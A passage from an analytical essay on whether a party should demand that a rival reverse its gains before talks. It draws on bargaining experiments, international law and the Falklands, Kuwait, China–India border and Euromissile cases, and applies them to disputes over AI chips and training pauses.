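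Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his colleagues tested Osgood's ideas under more controlled conditions in the 1970s and 1980s. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. The volunteers thought they were playing against another person, but the experimenters had set the opponent's strategy in advance. In the GRIT condition, the opponent announced that it meant to cooperate and then did so. In the comparison conditions, it might match the volunteer's last move or cooperate about half the time, without explanation. Volunteers cooperated more with the opponent that followed GRIT, and small groups responded as well as individuals did. Announcing the intention and repeating the friendly moves both helped.

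The experiments support announcing a gesture and repeating it, but they are weaker evidence that a suspicious security ministry would respond as the volunteers did. The volunteers had little at stake and could see each move at once, whereas a government may take months to find out whether its rival has stopped a training run.

Such a ministry wants to know whether the gesture is a trick. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models how a state can prove it is trustworthy. Its gesture must sacrifice enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, but not so much that it also deters an honest one. Suppose an honest government would gain 20 from lasting cooperation, and a dishonest one would gain 12 by winning its rival's trust and then breaking its word. If the rival is sure to respond to the gesture, only an honest government would give up between 12 and 20 to make it. If the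 chance of a response is only even, the range drops to between 6 and 10, so wary parties should begin with smaller gestures. Kydd's main result is that reassurance can work when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He uses it to discuss the concessions that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made at the end of the Cold War.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted.

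Reversing a gain could be a gesture of this kind, since it means giving up something valuable. But Kydd's reasoning works best if the government could comfortably have kept the gain. If its rival will not meet until the gain is reversed, and the government badly needs the meeting, even a dishonest government would reverse it. The rival would then learn less about the government's honesty than if it had not demanded the reversal.

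### Concessions that nobody can take back

In the exchanges described above, a party that feels cheated can often withdraw what it has given. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies what happens when it can't. Two players each choose a level of cooperation in every round, and neither may ever lower it. Raising it makes the player who does so worse off and the other better off. A player who feels cheated can only refuse to go further, so each has to hold back some cooperation to give the other a reason to keep its side of the agreement. In the best arrangement available to them, cooperation starts low and rises gradually. When payoffs are smooth, meaning small changes in cooperation make only small changes to what each player gets, cooperation also stops short of the level that would be best for both, however patient they are.

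To see why cooperation stops short, suppose each player's payoff in a round is twice the other's level of cooperation minus the square of its own. Both would do best if both cooperated at level 1. Close to that level, one more small step lowers a player's payoff almost as much as a matching step by the other would raise it, and the matching step comes a round later. If the players value the next round at 90 per cent of the present one, cooperation cannot rise above 0.9, but this hardly matters because each would then get 0.99 per round instead of 1. If the rounds are so far apart that the next one counts for only half as much as the present one, cooperation cannot rise above 0.5 and each gets at most 0.75. Parties who have to make permanent concessions should therefore meet often.

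A developer that teaches a rival its training methods makes a concession it cannot take back, and so does a state that scraps its chips. If the other side demands the whole concession before talks begin, it is asking for more than the players in the model would give even after many rounds. A party that offers a suspension can concede more at the start because it can end the suspension later, but this also makes the suspension worth less to the rival.

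### Backing down in public

A party may be willing to reverse a gain but unwilling to be seen yielding to a rival. If it acts after a private request, it can give its own reasons, such as a review that found the measure too expensive. If it acts after a public demand, anyone can see that it gave in. Domestic critics will say so, and other rivals may conclude that demands work.

An experiment published in 1968 by the psychologist Bert Brown showed that people will give up money to avoid looking weak. Teenage boys played a bargaining game about moving goods by truck, against an opponent whom Brown had instructed to exploit them. Each boy then received comments supposedly from classmates who had been watching. Some were told that they had looked foolish, others that they had looked good because they had played fair. When the boys could then charge the opponent tolls, those who thought they had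 looked foolish retaliated more heavily, even though it cost them money. They did so especially when they believed the opponent would not find out what it had cost them.

Political scientists have studied a related problem called audience costs, the disapproval a leader faces at home for making a public commitment and then going back on it. In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz of Stanford University told 1,127 American adults about one foreign country invading another. Some read that the US president had stayed out from the beginning, and others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back and then done nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the outcome abroad was the same. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later found that part of this kind of disapproval comes from people who dislike the threat itself, so 16 points probably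 overstates the effect of inconsistency alone.

A leader who has sworn never to withdraw a chip rule would face audience costs for withdrawing it, and one who has sworn not to negotiate until it is withdrawn would face them for negotiating. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders can use audience costs on purpose, because a demand is more believable if dropping it would be embarrassing. That may help a party that expects to win, but if the other side holds out, the party has only made its own retreat more embarrassing. China avoided this in 2024 by leaving its conditions vague.

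The reason a leader gives for backing down also affects how the public reacts. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about an imagined crisis with Japan in the East China Sea, in which their government threatened force and then backed down. Disapproval was lower if the government explained that a conflict would damage the economy, accepted United Nations mediation or presented restraint as part of China's peaceful character. An American military threat made backing down harder to accept. So a foreign government that wants Beijing to reverse something may do better to give it a respectable reason than to threaten it in public. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz similarly found that a US president who cited new information faced less disapproval for backing down.

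None of these surveys measures what leaders do. People who read a paragraph about an invented crisis have not read a party newspaper's interpretation of it, and they give their opinion within minutes. Disapproval in a survey may not lose a leader any votes, and some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise their government even when promised anonymity. Leaders can also avoid having to back down by never making a clear threat. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied historical crises and concluded that leaders usually prefer ambiguous threats and that audiences care more about the policy than about consistency. The experiments are good evidence that explanations change opinions, but whether a particular government would dare to back down depends on many other things too.

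A side can also reverse its gains in secret. This spares it embarrassment, but usually shifts the embarrassment to the side that demanded the reversal, which has to look as though it settled for less. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that they would be gone within months, provided that Moscow never mentioned it. The United States removed them the following spring, but for years the public saw only a Soviet retreat.

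The parties can sometimes share the loss of face by renaming the talks. In 1985, for example, Washington and Moscow opened "new" negotiations that covered missiles, rather than resuming their old talks.

### Why the holder overvalues what it holds

Even without an audience, the party that made the gain may value it more than it did before. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler demonstrated this effect with coffee mugs in 1990. They gave some students a mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and told others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups faced the same choice between a mug and cash, but the median owner wanted $7.12 and the median chooser only $3.12. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

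If governments behave like the owners, reversal becomes harder to obtain. In the running example, A needed a two-thirds chance of agreement before it would give up its gain. If A counts losses double, it needs a four-fifths chance.

The political scientist Jack Levy pointed out that people get used to a gain quickly but are slow to accept a loss. When one side takes something from another, it soon treats the new situation as normal, while the side that lost it still compares everything with the old one. Each then sees the other's proposal as a loss, and people who face losses tend to take more risks. On this view, a demand for reversal would get harder to meet every month, even if the gain stayed the same size. That is an argument for raising the demand early, and for agreeing to a standstill before the first side takes more and gets used to that too.

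How far this carries over to governments is uncertain. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the gap between owners' and buyers' prices disappeared when people were first trained in the pricing procedure and allowed to practise. Officials who regularly trade concessions may be more like Plott and Zeiler's subjects than like students who have just been given a mug, though their voters have had less practice.

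### What it is worth to get talks started

A party that refuses to attend talks until earlier gains are reversed is asking for a concession in return for attending. How much the other side should concede depends on how often talks succeed. The best figures come from wars. In *Words of War* (2025), Eric Min, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, records the days on which the two sides were negotiating in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They negotiated on 11 per cent of war days before 1945 and on 28 per cent afterwards. Across both periods, 137 rounds of talks collapsed and 52 brought peace.

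Wars since 1945 have involved more talks than earlier wars, partly because outsiders push for them. Third parties prompted 23 per cent of negotiations before 1945 and 67 per cent since. Compared with a day without talks, the odds that a war will end are nearly twelve times as high on a day when the warring states are holding talks they arranged themselves, but only about three times as high when outsiders arranged the talks. Min concludes that many governments now negotiate without wanting a settlement, because refusing would look bad or because negotiating will leave them better placed to fight if the talks fail.

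Mediators may choose the most hopeless wars, in which case their talks would fail more often even if everyone were sincere. Min looked for signs of this in 151 attempts at outside intervention between 1945 and 1999. Half came in the first third of the war, before anyone could be sure it was hopeless, and outsiders did not try to intervene more often in wars over graver issues. This makes the explanation less likely, though mediators may know things about a war that a dataset leaves out.

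Attending talks can still harm the party that agrees to it. Min argues that governments at war often avoid negotiating because an offer to talk can signal weakness to the enemy and to their own people. When Fidel Castro proposed talks to President Johnson in 1964, he added that Johnson should not take his conciliatory attitude as a sign of weakness. One side may therefore demand a large concession in return for attending, while the other gains little from its attendance. Reversing a prior gain is usually too large a concession, because the holder gives up a lasting advantage in return for the presence of a rival that may have come only to gain time.

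Not all of this transfers to AI. Battles show both sides who is stronger, and Min finds that talks are more likely to end a war when recent fighting has clearly favoured one side. Rival AI developers have no equivalent and may not know who is ahead. But they can, if anything, gain time more easily than an army can, since a company can keep training its next model in private while its representatives negotiate. A party would do well to consider what its rival will be doing between sessions before it makes concessions to get a meeting.

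## Seized territory: the Falklands, Kuwait and the China–India border

A government that loses land to an invader can base its demand for withdrawal on law as well as on its own interests, because the invader had no right to take the land and has a duty to leave. If any legal rule required withdrawal before talks, it would probably be among the rules on unlawful acts between states.

### The duties to stop and to restore

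The standard statement of those rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 30, a state that is still committing a wrongful act must stop (cessation). Under Article 35, it must also make restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the act. It is excused from restitution if this is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the victim's benefit from receiving restitution instead of money. Article 36 requires compensation for any remaining loss.

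According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, the exception for disproportionate burdens does not apply to cessation. The commission treats an occupier's withdrawal from land it has unlawfully annexed as cessation, so the occupier can't stay by showing that leaving would hurt it more than regaining the land would help the victim. James Crawford, who steered the articles to completion, noted in a United Nations report of 2000 that a state may also have no right to choose compensation over restitution when another state has unlawfully seized territory.

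But a state can demand cessation only while the broken rule is still in force. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, then took them home early. By the time arbitrators ruled in 1990, the three years had run out, so they found no continuing breach to end. If two states agreed to a six-month pause in training AI models and one of them trained through it, a ruling in the seventh month would come too late to order cessation, though the other state could still claim reparation.

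"Restoring the status quo ante" had two possible meanings in the case of rented chips. For Article 35, the commission chose a return to the earlier situation, because this avoids guessing what would otherwise have happened. It left any remaining loss to compensation. If cutting off a country's access to chips were unlawful, its government could demand that access be restored, but it would have to seek money for the lost year of computing and prove the loss.

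A state may also get back less than it hopes when the other side broke only a procedural duty. The International Law Commission (2001) warns that restitution in such cases should not give the victim more than it would have had if the other state had followed the procedure. If Washington had been legally bound to consult Beijing before issuing a chip rule and had not done so, restitution might mean holding the consultation, which might lead to the same rule.

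### Retaliating during negotiations

In 1978 the US airline Pan American planned to fly from the US west coast to Paris through London, where passengers would change to a smaller aircraft. France objected that its aviation agreement with the United States did not allow the change of aircraft, and on 3 May French authorities stopped the passengers from getting off in Paris. The next day the United States proposed arbitration. On 9 May, before France had answered, the United States also began proceedings to ban French airlines from flying to the west coast through Montreal. France agreed in principle to arbitration on 13 May, the United States ordered the ban on 31 May, and the two governments signed an arbitration agreement in July. The ban never took effect.

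The Arbitral Tribunal in the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) decided that Pan American had the right to change aircraft in London. It then considered whether the United States could retaliate during negotiations. Such retaliation, called a countermeasure, would normally be unlawful, but the law excuses it as a response to an earlier unlawful act. The arbitrators held that the United States had been entitled to act because no rule prohibited countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them also offered a way to settle the dispute faster. They thought countermeasures should restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating, as "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A state largely loses the right to start new countermeasures once a court can order interim measures.

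The American ban would have cost the French airlines rather more than France's action had cost Pan American. One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts that the ban was proportionate. The majority also considered the principle at stake, which affected American aviation agreements with many other countries, and concluded that the ban was not clearly excessive.

Washington threatened a countermeasure and offered arbitration at the same time, without requiring France to let the passengers off first. In the running example, A's gain has left the disagreement payoffs at 40 for A and 10 for B, so A can expect 65 of the 100. If B takes a countermeasure that lowers A's disagreement payoff by 30 and leaves B's unchanged, both have a disagreement payoff of 10 and they split the 100 evenly, although A has given nothing back. If the countermeasure also lowers B's disagreement payoff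 by 5, A gets 52.5 and B gets 47.5. That is nearly as much as B would have got from reversal, and B doesn't have to persuade A to go first. If the talks fail, however, the two sides have 15 between them instead of the 50 they would have had without the countermeasure.

The commission's articles build on this case. Before taking a countermeasure, a state must demand that the other side comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can act at once if delay would endanger its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the other side complies. A state that retaliates and is wrong about the original breach may itself have broken the law.

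A state generally needs no legal justification to decline a meeting. The International Law Commission (2001) classes limits on diplomatic contact as retorsion, along with embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Retorsion covers unfriendly acts that break no obligation, so a state can take them whatever its motive. Unless it has promised to negotiate, it is largely free to make reversal a precondition for talks. But the law doesn't require other states to do the same. Talks don't change an invader's duty to withdraw, and its victim can attend them without giving up the right to demand withdrawal.

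The duties to stop and restore all depend on an unlawful act, and many gains in AI involve none. No treaty forbids a company from training a stronger model or a government from buying more chips. The legality of some export rules is in dispute. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 over American chip controls, which Washington defends on national security grounds. The commission's articles also cover only states, so they would apply to a company's release of a model only if the release were attributable to a state.

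The parties can change this for the future by agreeing to a binding standstill. If one of them then takes a prohibited step, the other can invoke the duty to stop and restore, even though the same step would have been lawful before the agreement.

### Talking without conceding the claim

A wronged party may still worry that its attendance will look like acceptance of the other side's gain. Twelve governments faced a similar problem when they negotiated *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959, United Nations Treaty Series). Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union recognised any of these claims.

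Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, nothing in the treaty counts as giving up a claim or changing a government's position on another government's claim. While the treaty is in force, no activity can support or weaken a claim, and no government may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The article does not stop Argentina from building another research station, but the station would give it no legal advantage over Britain, so Britain has no legal reason to want the station removed before a meeting.

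A without-prejudice clause works well when the parties are mainly worried about legal consequences. A hut on the ice used to matter largely because its owner might cite it as evidence of sovereignty, but a data centre trains models regardless of what two governments agree about its legal significance. China could attend talks on chips under such a clause without giving up any legal argument, but its companies would still be short of chips during the talks.

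### The Falklands, 1982

On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory about 300 miles off its coast that it also claimed. The ruling junta gambled that Britain would protest and then accept the result. Altman defines a fait accompli by this kind of gamble in his count.

The next day, the UN's *Security Council resolution 502 (1982)* demanded an immediate end to hostilities and an immediate withdrawal of all Argentine forces, then called on both governments to seek a diplomatic solution. Ten members voted in favour, Panama voted against, and China, Poland, Spain and the Soviet Union abstained. The resolution put withdrawal first, and demanded it while only calling for diplomacy, but it did not tell Britain to avoid talks until the Argentines had left. Although British ministers refused to negotiate about sovereignty under occupation, they spent much of the next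 seven weeks discussing the terms of a withdrawal through intermediaries.

Alexander (1982), in a paper for the British government, counted three series of draft settlements that the government had seriously considered. The first came from Haig, the US secretary of state, who flew between the capitals in April. He proposed that both sides' forces leave, that British, Argentine and American representatives oversee the islands in the meantime, and that the two governments settle the islands' future by the end of the year. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, thought his terms close to surrender, but her government asked him to put them to Argentina first. On 29 April the junta turned them down because they did not guarantee Argentine sovereignty, so Thatcher never had to refuse them herself. The United States openly sided with Britain the next day.

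Peru's president then offered a shorter plan, which he had worked out with the Americans. In *Points put to Mr. Haig on 4 May*, the British foreign secretary proposed that both sides cease fire immediately and, within seven days, withdraw their forces from the area within 200 nautical miles of the islands. Brazil, Peru, West Germany and the United States would send a contact group to the islands until the parties reached a final settlement. On 2 May a British submarine had sunk the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people, and on 4 May an Argentine missile hit the destroyer HMS *Sheffield*. Argentina rejected the plan and took the dispute to the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar.

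On 17 May Britain gave the UN Secretary-General a draft interim agreement that Armstrong (1982), the head of the Cabinet Office, described as the furthest Britain would go. Both sides would withdraw within two weeks, and a UN administrator would run the islands in consultation with the islanders' elected councils while the two governments negotiated. The draft cited Article 40 of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to call for provisional measures without prejudice to anyone's rights or claims. Argentina could therefore have withdrawn without admitting that the islands were British.

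Argentina's reply included South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands, two other British territories in the South Atlantic. British forces had recaptured South Georgia on 25 April, so Argentina was asking Britain to give up a gain of its own. Pérez de Cuéllar suggested leaving them out of the withdrawal, without prejudice to their status. Argentina also wanted its citizens to be free to settle in the Falklands during the interim period, and would not accept a role for the elected councils. Pérez de Cuéllar told the Security Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 May 1982 from the Secretary-General* (1982) that the two sides had made substantial progress but not the accommodations needed to end the conflict. British troops landed the next day. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, after a war that killed 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders.

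By May 1982 Britain and Argentina both accepted in principle that Argentine troops would leave, but they disagreed about what would happen to the islands afterwards. To Britain, the status quo ante meant a British administration as well as no Argentine troops. Under Argentina's terms, the old administration would not have returned if the talks failed, and by then new settlers might have changed the population whose wishes Britain had promised to respect. So even after withdrawing its troops, Argentina would have kept much of the advantage the invasion had given it in the absence of an agreement.

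A mutual withdrawal would have favored Argentina because its troops would still have been only 300 miles away, while British troops had come 8,000 miles and the government could not easily have sent them a second time. Winter was also approaching, so Britain could not keep its fleet waiting for long. The junta had brought cheering crowds into the streets of Buenos Aires in April and would have struggled to justify withdrawing without securing the islands.

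Britain's terms hardened once it was winning. Thatcher withdrew the May offer before the landings, and on 4 June Britain vetoed a Security Council call for a ceasefire because it did not guarantee that the Argentines would leave. After the war Argentina wanted to discuss ownership, but Britain refused, and talks in Bern in 1984 broke down over this. In Madrid in 1989 the two governments agreed that their talks would not affect either side's claim, using a clause similar to Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. They restored diplomatic relations four months later, though both still claim the islands.

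### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq and Kuwait were negotiating until the day before Iraq invaded. In July 1990 the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and stealing from a shared oilfield, and he wanted relief from Iraq's war debts. Talks in Jeddah broke down on 1 August, and the Iraqi army crossed the border the next day.

Within hours the Security Council adopted Resolution 660 by fourteen votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. It demanded that Iraq withdraw "immediately and unconditionally" to the positions its forces had held on 1 August, and called on Iraq and Kuwait to begin intensive negotiations immediately. Like Resolution 502, it placed withdrawal before negotiations, but it added a baseline date, which left little room to argue about what counted as withdrawal. It did not specify what should happen if Iraq wanted to negotiate first. The word "unconditionally"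 ruled out concessions in exchange for withdrawal, though the disputes over oil and debt could still be negotiated.

Iraq declared Kuwait annexed on 8 August. Four days later Saddam proposed settling every occupation in the region on the same principles. Israel would leave the Arab territories it occupied, Syria would leave Lebanon, Iraq and Iran would withdraw from each other's land, and the parties would make arrangements for Kuwait. Linking so many disputes made agreement very unlikely, since it required concessions from governments that had no part in the invasion and could not rely on Iraq to do its share. The proposal may still have served Saddam's purposes, because it let him present himself to Arab audiences as a champion of the Palestinians and accuse the Security Council of enforcing only some of its resolutions.

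President George H. W. Bush rejected the linkage because it would have rewarded the invasion, but at the United Nations on 1 October he said that Iraq's unconditional departure might open the way for Iraq and Kuwait to settle their differences, and for Arabs and Israelis to settle theirs. Saddam could perhaps have used this to claim some credit for withdrawing, though Bush had promised nothing in return. An Arab–Israeli peace conference opened in Madrid a year later.

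Saddam did give up one gain quickly. In mid-August he offered Iran the land that Iraq still held from their war of 1980–88, and his troops began to leave within days. Iran had wanted the land back for two years and had not raised its demand or made a new threat. Saddam gave it up because he now needed a quiet eastern border, and more soldiers in the south, more than he needed the land.

The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on 6 August and in November authorised force if Iraq had not complied by 15 January 1991. James Baker, the US secretary of state, still met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, for more than six hours in Geneva on 9 January, but said he had come to communicate and not to negotiate. The United States therefore required withdrawal before it would bargain, but not before it would meet.

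Bombing began on 17 January. In February Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for its troops to leave within three weeks and for the UN resolutions against it to lapse afterwards. Bush demanded that the troops start leaving by noon on 23 February and finish in a week. He also refused to let the resolutions lapse, because they held Iraq liable for the damage. The two timetables now differed by two weeks, but many in Washington doubted that Saddam meant to keep his word and did not want him to leave with his army intact. The coalition attacked on the ground on 24 February and drove the Iraqis out in four days.

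Restoring Kuwait's territory did not undo all the harm, because Iraqi troops had set fire to hundreds of oil wells and many people had died. A UN commission awarded $52.4 billion in compensation, which Iraq paid from its oil revenues, finishing in January 2022. The settlement roughly followed the legal distinction between restitution and compensation, with the land returned first and money covering what could not be restored.

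Military force ended the occupations of the Falklands and Kuwait after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Demanding withdrawal helped Britain and Kuwait gather allies and justify the use of force, but refusing to negotiate would not by itself have removed Argentina from the Falklands. A government that refuses to discuss AI safety until a rival deletes a model has no comparable way to force the deletion.

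### The China–India border, 2020–24

India and China have never agreed on a map of the Line of Actual Control, which separates their armies in the Himalayas. Each army patrols up to where it thinks the line runs, so the patrols overlap. In the spring of 2020 Chinese troops moved into several disputed areas of eastern Ladakh and blocked Indian patrols from places they had previously reached. On 15 June soldiers from the two armies fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged that four of its soldiers had died.

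India demanded that both sides return to their positions of April 2020. China replied that Indian troops had crossed the line first. India accused China of violating 1990s agreements to limit forces near the line, but the two governments had never agreed where the line ran, so neither could easily prove that the other had crossed it. Neither took the dispute to a court. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made India's case harder to argue when he said, four days after the fight, that nobody had entered Indian territory. This spared him from admitting a loss at home, but critics pointed out that it implied India had no territory to recover.

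The generals commanding the local forces first met on 6 June, before the fight, and had met 21 times by February 2024. Diplomats held another 17 meetings. India wanted the old positions back but did not make their return a condition for these talks. It withheld normal relations instead. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, said repeatedly that the state of the border would determine the state of the relationship. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, restricted visas and did not resume direct flights after the pandemic. Modi and Xi Jinping held no formal bilateral meeting for five years.

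China wanted to keep the border separate from the rest of the relationship. India insisted on linking them, but did so selectively. Trade still reached about $118 billion in the year to March 2024, mostly Chinese exports that Indian manufacturers needed.

The commanders settled one place at a time.

| Place and date | What the parties restored | What they did not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Galwan valley, July 2020 | Troops moved back from the site of the fight | Neither side patrols the buffer zone between them |
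| Pangong lake, February 2021 | China left the disputed north bank and removed what it had built there since April 2020 | India lost the ability to patrol as far along the bank as before |
| Gogra, August 2021, and Hot Springs, September 2022 | Both sides pulled back and took down temporary buildings | Buffer zones replaced earlier patrols |
| Depsang and Demchok, October 2024 | Indian patrols resumed towards points that China had blocked | Patrols reportedly need advance notice and coordination |

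A buffer zone keeps both armies out, so it stops soldiers from fighting over the land without deciding who owns it. It also restricts both sides equally from the day it begins, which benefits whichever side had less of a presence there before. At Pangong lake, India had patrolled about eight kilometres beyond its last permanent base. China withdrew from that stretch in 2021, but India could not return to it either. In early 2023 Indian newspapers reported on a paper by the police chief of Leh, the main town in Ladakh, who said that India no longer had a presence at 26 of the area's 65 patrol points. The losses resulted from restricted patrolling, some of it India's own choice.

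The deal at Pangong Lake was partly the result of an Indian gain. In late August 2020 Indian troops occupied heights on the south bank that overlooked Chinese positions. In February 2021 they left the heights, and Chinese troops left the north bank. India had gained something it could give back, as Washington had with its ban on French flights. Critics in India complained that the country gave up the heights without getting Depsang in return. Indian patrols at Depsang remained blocked for more than three and a half years after the deal, which is consistent with the complaint but doesn't show that China would have traded Depsang for the heights.

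On 21 October 2024 India announced an arrangement for patrols at Depsang and Demchok. Modi and Xi met in Kazan two days later, and patrols resumed in early November. The governments did not publish the text. Jaishankar told parliament in December that the steps taken elsewhere on the border were temporary and limited, and that the two sides could revisit them. This left open India's claim to its old patrols there, although a temporary buffer can last indefinitely if neither side wants to reopen the issue.

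India then restored much of the relationship before China had met all its demands. Modi visited China in August 2025, and direct flights resumed that October. Tens of thousands of extra troops were still near the line, along with the roads and barracks both armies had built for them since 2020. India had also wanted the troops withdrawn, but it had used most of its leverage on the patrols.

### Talking while withholding something else

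India held talks with China while continuing to press for reversal. The talks gave the commanders a way to prevent another fight, and no soldiers died in clashes in Ladakh after June 2020. A government that withholds talks loses both this way to prevent fighting and the chance to negotiate while it presses for reversal.

The approach is worthwhile only if the other side values what it is missing. Suppose the lost patrolling rights are worth 5 units a year to India, and it loses 2 units a year from cool relations. Over four years of waiting, cool relations lose it 8 units. Regaining all the rights would then make up for that loss in a little over a year and a half, while regaining only half would take more than three years. China has a reason to give way only if it values normal relations more than the positions, and it has less reason to hurry if trade keeps growing in the meantime.

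It is also hard to tell how much the withholding achieved. By 2024 China's economy was slowing and its relations with the United States were poor, so it had reason to want fewer quarrels anyway. Pressure was also growing on India, where companies were complaining that they couldn't get visas for Chinese engineers and the finance ministry's annual survey had argued for more Chinese investment. The October deal came just before the leaders met, which suggests that the meeting mattered to at least one of them but doesn't show which one conceded more to get it.

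A government in a dispute over chips could copy India's method by attending AI safety talks while withholding a state visit or a trade concession until the rival relaxed its controls. It would need to withhold something the rival wanted soon. Apart from the roads, China's positions in Ladakh were worth roughly as much to it in 2024 as in 2020, so India could wait four years without losing much. A rival with a lead in computing might train several generations of models in that time.

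## Missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1987

No treaty in the 1970s limited land-based missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic, so unlike Britain and Kuwait, the governments that quarrelled over these missiles could not appeal to a legal duty to withdraw. The Soviet Union twice refused to negotiate until NATO, the American-led alliance, reversed a step it had taken. In 1980 it wanted NATO to cancel a decision to station new missiles in Western Europe, and from late 1983 it wanted the missiles removed. It dropped both demands even though NATO had done neither. In 1987 it signed a treaty that eliminated the American missiles and a larger number of its own.

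### Who moved first

The Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, in 1976. It was more accurate than the SS-4s and SS-5s it replaced, and easier to hide. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton) cites a Communist Party official who said that a handful of men from defence and the arms industry made the decision without expert advice.

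NATO answered on 12 December 1979 with the dual-track decision. The United States would station 572 missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest slower cruise missiles. At the same time, the United States would offer Moscow talks on limiting both sides' missiles, and NATO would review how many it needed in light of the results. NATO (1979) called the programme "a credible response to unilateral Soviet TNF deployments", where TNF means theatre nuclear forces.

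Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, denied that the SS-20 had gained him anything. *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009), a Wilson Center document collection, includes a record of his June 1981 conversation with Willy Brandt, a former West German chancellor. Brezhnev told Brandt that each side had about 1,000 nuclear missiles and aircraft in or near Europe, counting British and French forces and the American aircraft based there, and that an old Soviet missile was retired for every SS-20 deployed. On this view NATO moved first, even though Brezhnev had already proposed, in October 1979, to reduce his missiles in the western Soviet Union if NATO added none.

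The SS-4s and SS-5s had one warhead each, so replacing them one for one with three-warhead SS-20s still tripled the number of warheads. Brezhnev made a better argument about the baseline when he pointed out to Brandt in 1982 that even his Western critics dated the imbalance from the arrival of the SS-20. None of them had complained of an imbalance when the Soviet Union had only the older missiles, yet the Americans now wanted those scrapped too.

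### The first demand

The Soviet Union at first refused to negotiate. Leonid Zamyatin, its chief spokesman on foreign affairs, wrote that NATO leaders had "destroyed the basis for negotiations", as The Press reported in *Soviets reaffirm stand against N.A.T.O. plan* (1979). Soviet officials then said that NATO would have to cancel or formally suspend the decision to restore that basis.

The demand lasted about six months. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, visited Moscow at the end of June 1980, and in early July the Soviet government sent Washington a new offer. Brezhnev described how his position had changed in a letter to Margaret Thatcher dated 21 August. His 1979 offer of cuts still stood, but only if NATO restored the situation that existed before its decision. He had also been willing to discuss the missiles in the next round of strategic arms talks, but those had to wait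 until SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, came into force, and the United States had postponed ratifying it indefinitely. He now proposed to start talks at once without either condition, provided they also covered American nuclear forces based within reach of the Soviet Union. Any agreement would take effect only after SALT II did.

Brezhnev still wanted to keep the missiles out, but he now meant to do so through the talks. Sir Ian Gilmour, a British minister, told Parliament that Moscow "seems to have dropped the unacceptable precondition" (Hansard, 1980). American and Soviet delegates held preliminary talks in Geneva that autumn.

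Brezhnev wrote to Thatcher that Moscow had agreed to talk because the Americans were speeding up their work on the missiles and the chance of a settlement could be lost. A letter meant to sway a NATO leader is weak evidence of what the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was thinking, but the reasoning fits the circumstances. Refusing to talk had not slowed the programme, and the missiles would not be ready until late 1983. Negotiating gave the Soviets three years to prevent a gain that NATO had announced but did not yet have. They could also appeal to the many West Europeans who opposed the missiles, which was harder while Moscow was refusing to talk.

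### Two years of talks and two build-ups

Formal talks opened on 30 November 1981. President Ronald Reagan had just proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own in the same class. Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise* put the Soviet total at 333 SS-20s and 280 older missiles. Brezhnev called the proposal "a mockery of reason", since he would be scrapping existing missiles while NATO destroyed nothing. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the hills near Geneva. Both governments turned down the plan, which would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and required the United States to give up the Pershing II.

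Moscow also tried a standstill in March 1982, when Brezhnev stopped new deployments in the European part of the Soviet Union and invited NATO to freeze its plans. A mutual freeze would have suited him, because he had hundreds of missiles in place and NATO had none to match them. François Mitterrand, the French president, had already told Brandt that he opposed such moratoria because 150 SS-20s were enough to destroy everything. The Soviet freeze did not apply to Asia, and Washington disputed that Moscow was keeping to it in Europe. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), more than 100 additional SS-20s had become operational since the talks began.

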